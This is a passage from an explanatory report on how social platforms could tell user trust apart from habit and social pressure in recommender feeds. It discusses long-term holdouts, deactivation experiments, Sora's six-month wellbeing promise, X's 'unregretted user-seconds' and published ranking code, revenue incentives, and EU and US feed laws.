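A platform can sometimes combine early signals with some of the real outcomes. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the example of a streaming service that tests a recommender on 90-day retention, enrolling users over twelve weeks. At a review in the fourth month, the service has 90-day results for about a third of the users and first-week engagement for all of them. It could use that third to check whether first-week engagement correctly predicts retention for this recommender.

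A surrogate measure can only be as good as the outcome it predicts. Asking users how likely they were to return improved Meta's forecasts of next-day visits, but even a perfect forecast would not show whether users trusted the feed.

### Google's study of what users learn

Google measured something closer to trust in search advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how the ads people had seen affected their willingness to click on later ones. They called a fall in willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

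A long A/B test can't directly measure changes in users' trust, because clicks also depend on which advertisements each group is seeing at the time. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a final period in which both groups saw the same advertisements. In a hypothetical example, one group sees poor advertisements for three months while the other sees the usual ones. Both groups then see the same advertisements, and the first group clicks on 4.6% of them while the second clicks on 5%. Unless the gap is due to chance, the groups' different experiences during those three months must have caused it.

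To track users' learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the test advertisements to a different random set of users each day. These users saw the same kind of advertisements as the long-term test group, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. They report that the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on drove this change. They judged quality by an advertisement's relevance and how good the page it led to was.

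Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to account for these effects. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues later tested how different advertisements in a social feed changed members' behaviour over time (*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, 2019). At Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

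In the Google study, people relied more on advertisements when earlier ones had been good, which would have mattered less if they had clicked only out of habit. A platform could test for the same effect in a feed by giving one group a new ranking and another the existing one for three months, then showing both groups the same posts for a week. If the group that had used the new ranking were more willing to open those posts or follow their advice, they would have learned to rely on the feed more.

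Google identified people by browser cookies, which many people delete, so its results might have applied only to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues checked for this and thought it unlikely, because such a bias wouldn't explain why quality predicted the results. Each study took about three months, so the researchers had few data points for their predictive model. A click is also a weaker sign of reliance in a feed, where people sometimes click on posts they distrust.

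### People who stay without wanting to

In the invented retention test, the new ranking kept more users because it showed fewer quarrels. But the platform could have reached the same 29.4 minutes and 97.5% by showing Ruth a count of her consecutive daily visits, which she wouldn't want to reset. It could also have moved her street's group chat into the app, so that leaving meant losing touch with her neighbours. A holdout would show that each change raised retention, but not whether it did so by earning trust, strengthening a habit or making it harder to leave.

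Economists have tried to separate these reasons by paying people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 1,660 US Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less. They paid a random group to do so before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised a measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, though people knew less about the news. Several weeks after the experiment, the paid group still used Facebook's mobile app over a fifth less than the control group. The break also cut the payment people wanted for giving up Facebook again by up to 14%.

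The lasting fall in Facebook use after a month away suggests that some earlier use came from habit, or from overestimating how much people would miss it, rather than from a settled judgement of what it was worth. But most of their use came back, and the experiment can't show how much of that was due to trust rather than to friends who had never left. The participants also knew they had deactivated, which may have affected how they reported their well-being.

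*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), also by Allcott and colleagues, describes two larger experiments run before the 2020 election. People who deactivated for six weeks reported a better emotional state than people who deactivated for only the first week, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. On average, then, deactivation improved mood slightly.

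Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested habit and self-control more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022), with about 2,000 US Android users. They paid a random group to cut their use of social media and some other apps for three weeks. The group's use fell by 39% while they were being paid and stayed below normal for weeks afterwards, which suggests that people had formed a habit. A random group also received a tool for setting daily time limits, which reduced their use by 16% over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits.

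"Digital Addiction" (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the paper's economic model, which treats the limits people choose in advance as a better guide to what they want than their use at the time. People may also limit their use of a feed they trust. For example, someone might set a limit because the feed is so good at finding repair videos that they never get round to the repairs.

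People can also trap one another on a platform. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied whether active users might prefer a platform not to exist, using an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment further.

The researchers asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others carried on. They then asked how much students would need if other participants on their campus were also being asked to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants on their campus to leave, themselves included. To encourage careful answers, the researchers told students that a randomly chosen offer might become real and that their answers would determine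 whether they received it.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone left, by their valuations | 60% | 46% |
| Share of users who preferred a world without the platform, when asked directly | 33% | 57% |

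The average user would have needed to be paid $55 to quit TikTok on their own, but would have paid $24 for everybody to quit. Among users who wanted a platform gone but stayed on it, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram said their main reason was fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers also asked students about maps apps, which have no comparable social pressure, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without those apps.

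The size of the trap is less certain. For TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, more users said they would prefer a world without it than put a negative value on its presence. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are highly correlated across individuals, but that doesn't explain why the percentages differ so much. Instagram's average value was negative although fewer than half its users gave a negative value, so a minority who gave strongly negative values must have pulled it down.

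The students might also have been thinking of others, since someone who finds TikTok harmless for herself might pay to get her roommate off it. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that students don't represent all users. Four weeks without an app on one campus also differs from a world in which the app never existed, where people might have built another way to keep in touch.

These experiments show that people can keep using a platform they would rather be without, so retention can be high even when trust is very low. None of them compared one ranking with another, and they don't show that any particular feed is untrustworthy.

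### Measures that could separate trust from habit

A platform could run a year-long holdout and try each of the following measures on a random sample of users in each group. No single measure is enough, but habit, social pressure and trust should affect them differently.

| Measure | What it would help to show | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use after a paid or enforced break | A lasting fall suggests that habit kept people there | Yes, for Facebook as a whole |
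| Uptake of time limits | Wide use suggests that people watch more than they intend to | Yes, for social media and other phone apps |
| Price of leaving alone and with everyone else | A large gap suggests that other people's use keeps them there | Yes, with students |
| Behaviour when it won't affect later recommendations | A gap suggests that people are managing the feed | Only a related test, with a music player |
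| Response to identical posts after months on different rankings | A gap shows what people have learned to expect | Yes, for advertisements on Google |
| Reliance on accurate and inaccurate posts | A growing gap suggests that trust is tracking accuracy | No published test on a feed appears to exist |

The last measure connects trust to trustworthiness. Suppose plumbers check a sample of the repair guides in two feeds and find that half are accurate. The platform then asks users which guides they followed. In both feeds, users initially follow half of the accurate guides and half of the inaccurate ones.

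| After six months | Accurate guides followed | Faulty guides followed | All guides followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Feed B | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A platform that measured only users' willingness to rely on the feed would choose feed B, although B's users have become more likely to follow bad advice. In feed A, total reliance hasn't changed, but users are relying on the right guides. This might be because A labels guides that experienced plumbers have tested, or because its users have learned more about plumbing. Randomly removing the labels for some users would help show which.

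The platform should make the same comparison between subjects. Suppose its repair guides are usually right and its health advice is often wrong. If Ruth's trust is well placed, she should follow the guides and check the advice. If she follows both equally, she may be judging the feed by how familiar it is. Ordinary feeds already contain mistakes, so the platform can test this without planting false posts. It should correct any mistakes it finds and tell the people who saw them. If Ruth then relies less on similar posts, that would be further evidence that her trust depends on accuracy.

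## Judging a platform's claim to serve users' considered preferences

Users can't check a platform's claim that it ranks posts by what they would endorse on reflection, because they see only their own feeds and none of the posts the ranking left out. Researchers, journalists and regulators could check it for them if they knew how the platform ranks posts, what it asks users and what it does with the answers.

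Suppose a platform announces that 80% of its users find their feed worthwhile. The survey might have offered mostly favourable options, or heavy users might have given most of the answers. Even if the figure is accurate, the platform may never use the answers in ranking.

| What the platform would disclose | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The objective and its weights, with the typical size of each term | Whether predicted endorsement is large enough to change the order of posts |
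| The survey's wording, answer options and timing | Whether users judged the content after thinking about it or reacted on the spot |
| Response rates for different groups, and the method of weighting | How much the result depends on guesses about people who didn't answer |
| Holdout results, including survey answers | Whether the ranking changed users' judgements over several months |
| The rule for launching changes, and past decisions where measures conflicted | Whether endorsement ever wins |

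The last row is probably the most informative. Suppose viewing time and survey answers move in opposite directions in 12 of the 40 changes a platform tests in a year. If managers follow viewing time in 11 of those 12, endorsement has little influence, whatever its weight in the formula.

People can use published ranking details to manipulate the ranking, as the Knight First Amendment Institute warned when Twitter released its code. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold survey results or launch decisions, because a creator can't push a video up the ranking by learning that 52% of users found their feeds worthwhile.

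### Sora's six-month promise

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If they didn't, he wrote, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would close Sora.

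Few platforms have made a promise this specific. It sets out who judges whether it was kept, over what period, and what happens if it wasn't. It covers months of use rather than single videos.

OpenAI said in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the Sora app to maximise creation. By default, the feed favoured people the user followed or interacted with, and videos the system predicted were most likely to inspire them to make their own. Users could also instruct the feed in ordinary language. OpenAI said it would periodically poll users on their wellbeing and offer to let them adjust their feeds.

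OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals the ranking might use, including views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, an author's follower count and the user's ChatGPT history (which the user could switch off). It gives no weights. Answers to the wellbeing polls aren't on the list, although the list may be incomplete. So the polls could have led some users to change their settings without affecting how the system ranked videos for anyone else.

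Ranking for creation also doesn't guarantee better results on the six-month test. Remixing a video is still recorded behaviour, and a user who remixes ten videos late at night may regret it the next day, even though making videos with friends takes more effort than scrolling and might well improve someone's life. OpenAI would have needed to compare the two measures to know whether raising one raised the other.

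Altman qualified this by saying that if users truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do it, although it wanted people to use the app only if they considered the time well spent. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* took this as putting responsibility back on users, and argued that Sora had the same heavy personalisation and quick feedback loops as its competitors. Altman's position is defensible, because a platform that lets users set the standard has to accept answers it dislikes. But OpenAI didn't explain how it would tell whether somebody who scrolls angrily for an hour truly wants to, on reflection.

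OpenAI also didn't define "users" in its promise. Suppose 1,000 people join Sora, and 300 still use it six months later. Of those 300, 200 say their lives are better for it, as do 200 of the 700 who left. Sora would pass with 67% if OpenAI asked only current users, but fail with 40% if it asked everyone who joined.

Users would also have to guess what their lives would have been like without the app. OpenAI let people in by invitation, so it could have delayed some invitations at random and compared the wellbeing of people who had the app with that of people still waiting.

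On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, six days before people who joined on launch day reached six months. The app kept running until 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, so OpenAI still had time to ask them the question. It doesn't appear to have published any answers, or any results from the wellbeing polls.

An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited focus and growing demand for compute as reasons for closing Sora, and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora used significant compute and that downloads had fallen 45% by January. A deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI also ended. The Decoder described a wider shift of compute towards coding tools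 and business customers.

Reece (2026), a blogger, pointed out on the day of the announcement that Altman had made his promise almost exactly six months earlier. Reece approved of the decision and called the app a distraction that was too expensive to run. But closing Sora didn't fulfill the promise, because Altman had tied closure to what users said about their lives. The fall in downloads can't replace those answers, since downloads measure new installations, not whether existing users were glad they had the app. It is unclear whether users were asked, or what they said if they were.

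### Unregretted time on X

In January 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that its aim was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds", and that too much negativity on the platform increased user time but not unregretted user time, as Social Media Today reported. This aim is close to endorsement on reflection, since regret is a judgement people make afterwards. Musk also conceded that total time can rise while the feed gets worse for its users.

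To measure unregretted time, X would have to ask a random sample of users about their recent sessions and subtract the time they regretted from the time they spent. In this invented example, the platform changes its ranking between the two rows.

| | Minutes per day | Minutes regretted | Minutes unregretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| After | 36 | 15 | 21 |

Total time rises by 20% and unregretted time falls by 12.5%. Only the first column is available from viewing records.

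The figures Musk has published are also totals. *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reported that Musk had posted a graph with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion user seconds. When he announced changes to the ranking in October 2026, he shared a chart of daily active seconds and claimed they were growing exponentially. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that nobody has independently verified the figures and that the available data don't establish exponential growth.

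Musk once polled users on his own page, in 2023, mentioning unregretted minutes and asking how the feed compared with six months earlier. According to Gizmodo, 49.5% of voters said it was better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse. Those figures add up to 103.6%, so at least one must be wrong. Even with correct figures, the poll would be poor evidence, because voters selected themselves and people who had left Twitter were unlikely to see it. A feed can also improve while users still regret most of their time on it.

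Outsiders can learn much more from X's published code than from what OpenAI provided for Sora. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 version adds 0.004 points for each second the user is predicted to spend on a post. The predictions the paper describes include replies, profile visits, link clicks and reports, but not regret. The code has a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed, so anyone who leaves after ten posts won't see it. The code also has a mechanism for withholding posts, which is off by default. It withholds particular posts from particular viewers, so it wouldn't provide the kind of holdout needed to measure long-run trust.

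Other important information is missing. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that outside experts found an earlier release not very meaningful because the data behind the AI models were unclear. X has also introduced Under the Hood, a tool that lets active users download a record of any labels applied to their account or posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. This may help people who suspect X of hiding their posts, but it doesn't help readers judge whether the ranking serves them.

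Musk seems to have been dissatisfied with the feed himself. In June 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that X had become more aggressive and that the algorithm encouraged this. Musk replied that X needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm", according to *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). X introduced the boost for mutual followers the next month. Bier later presented it as a remedy for ragebait, but Engadget's writer saw no such improvement in their own feed (*Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

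The October changes concern attention. They include a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will view a post and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't said how much influence the new models have or whether every user has them yet.

These changes could help in some cases. A detailed explanation that gets few likes might still hold readers' attention, and the new models could find it. Finishing a post is also better evidence of interest than pausing on it. But Ruth might finish reading a quarrel because she wants to know who wins, then abandon a repair guide halfway because she has found the step she needed.

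A more accurate prediction of viewing time can also make the ranking worse for Ruth. With X's August weights, and without the bonus for mutual followers, the repair guide from the invented example would score 0.05 for likes, 0.05 for replies and 0.10 for viewing time, or 0.20 in total. Suppose the old model predicted that Ruth would watch the quarrel for 40 seconds and the new one correctly predicts 90. The correction adds 0.20 to the quarrel's score, as much as the guide's entire score.

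The October changes improve X's predictions of how long people will look, but its stated goal depends on whether they regret looking. X could show whether the changes serve that goal by publishing what users said about their time on the platform before and after the changes.

### How revenue affects the objective

A platform that sells advertising can show more advertisements when users spend more time viewing, as Tom's Guide notes in discussing X. IBTimes UK cautions that Musk's announcement doesn't establish this as his reason for the changes. The incentive still matters, because a company may keep a change that earns more money even if it intends no harm.

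OpenAI made a similar argument when it launched Sora. It said that many problems with other apps came from ways of making money that conflict with users' wellbeing, and that its only current plan for revenue was to eventually let people pay for extra videos when demand was high. Axios' *Meta and OpenAI lean into social AI video* (2025) reported that OpenAI denied having any current plans for advertising in the app.

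Subscriptions give a platform a reason to keep users, but less reason to prolong each visit. Suppose that under an engagement ranking, users spend 30 minutes a day on the platform and 97% of them stay from month to month. Under a new ranking based on endorsement, they spend 27 minutes a day and more of them stay. Advertising earns 0.4 cents a minute, and a subscription costs $5 a month. If retention is constant, the average user stays for 1/(1 − retention) months.

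| Ranking | Monthly retention | Advertising, first month | Advertising, whole stay | Subscription, first month | Subscription, whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 97.0% | $3.60 | $120 | $5 | $167 |
| Endorsement, small gain in retention | 97.2% | $3.24 | $116 | $5 | $179 |
| Endorsement, larger gain in retention | 97.5% | $3.24 | $130 | $5 | $200 |

The subscription business gains from the new ranking in both cases. The advertising business gains only if retention improves enough, and even then its revenue falls by 10% at first.

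Subscriptions don't guarantee that a platform will rank by endorsement. Some people keep paying because they forget to cancel or because their friends are on the platform. Charging for extra videos, as OpenAI planned, would reward the company for getting people to make more of them, whether or not they were glad they had.

Sora had no advertising, so long sessions brought in no revenue, but its videos still cost money to generate. OpenAI closed the app when it gave other products priority on the same computers. A platform that gives up income from attention needs another source of income, or it may close before it can find out what users think after six months.

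### When a survey and a visit count conflict

The New York Times reported in November 2020 on an internal Facebook experiment in which managers had to choose between the two kinds of measure. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be considered bad. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts.

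The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The team tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but visits didn't fall. Facebook approved the second version.

The platform's managers could defend the compromise. The weaker version still demoted posts that users considered harmful, and people who visit less may miss things they value. The survey also did not ask users whether they were glad to have seen a post.

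The order of events shows that the company used users' answers to choose which posts to demote, but let the number of visits limit how far to demote them. An outsider who saw only the final formula would find a term based on users' judgements and might conclude that those judgements took priority. Meta's survey-based systems of 2026 leave open which would take priority, because their published tests showed no conflict between users' judgements and visits.

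Visits that fall during a short test can also recover later, as use did in Facebook's notification experiment. Facebook would have had to keep a group of users on the stronger demotion for many months to find out whether their visits would recover too.

### What *Better Feeds* asks for

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, published *Better Feeds* in March 2025 as a guide for platforms and policymakers. The guide argues that platforms should design recommenders for long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match what users deliberately want over time. It also calls for evidence similar to that in the first table.

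Platforms would publish the kinds of data their recommenders use, how heavily the systems weight each kind, how they measure long-term value, and what measures they use to judge product teams. The last disclosure matters because a team that earns its bonuses from daily visits has a reason to keep the endorsement weight low.

*Better Feeds* also recommends that platforms run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to independent audit. A year is long enough to detect delayed effects like the one in the notification experiment. However, retention can reflect either trust or habit, so a platform should also ask both groups whether their time on it was worthwhile.

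Finally, the guide calls for platforms to offer users a choice of recommenders, with at least one designed for long-term value, and to give minors such a feed by default. The default could have more effect than the choice, since many people never change their settings. It would also make the definition of long-term value more important. Each platform would have to choose a survey question, and a platform that asked whether videos matched users' interests could claim to comply without finding out whether users endorsed what they saw.

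### What the law requires

No major law on feeds in the EU or the United States requires a platform to rank by what users endorse. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the evidence needed to check a platform's claim that it does. It requires all but small online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms can do this in words, without publishing numerical weights.

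Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and regulators can ask the platforms to explain how they design and test their algorithms. Approved researchers can request internal data, but only to study systemic risks and how platforms reduce them. They might therefore obtain survey or holdout results that the public never sees.

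These large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (automated analysis of a person's characteristics and behaviour). A chronological list of posts from followed accounts can meet this requirement, but a feed that predicts what Ruth would endorse can't, because it needs personal data. She can therefore opt out of personalised ranking, but the law doesn't entitle her to a personalised feed with a better objective.

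In 2024, California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act. With some exceptions, both laws bar platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. They define an addictive feed mainly by its use of information about the user or the user's device to select or order posts. Neither definition depends on whether the feed is designed to increase viewing time or to show users what they endorse.

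The legal definition of an addictive feed depends on whether the feed uses personal data, so a platform that replaced its engagement ranking with predictions from users' survey answers would usually still have one. The definition has a practical advantage, since an inspector can establish whether a feed uses personal data far more easily than what it optimises for. But it gives platforms no reason to choose a better objective for young users, and it can restrict a feed that a teenager would endorse along with one they would regret.

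New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She proposed a version of the rules in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law at an early stage of a challenge by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. Individual companies then filed their own lawsuits.
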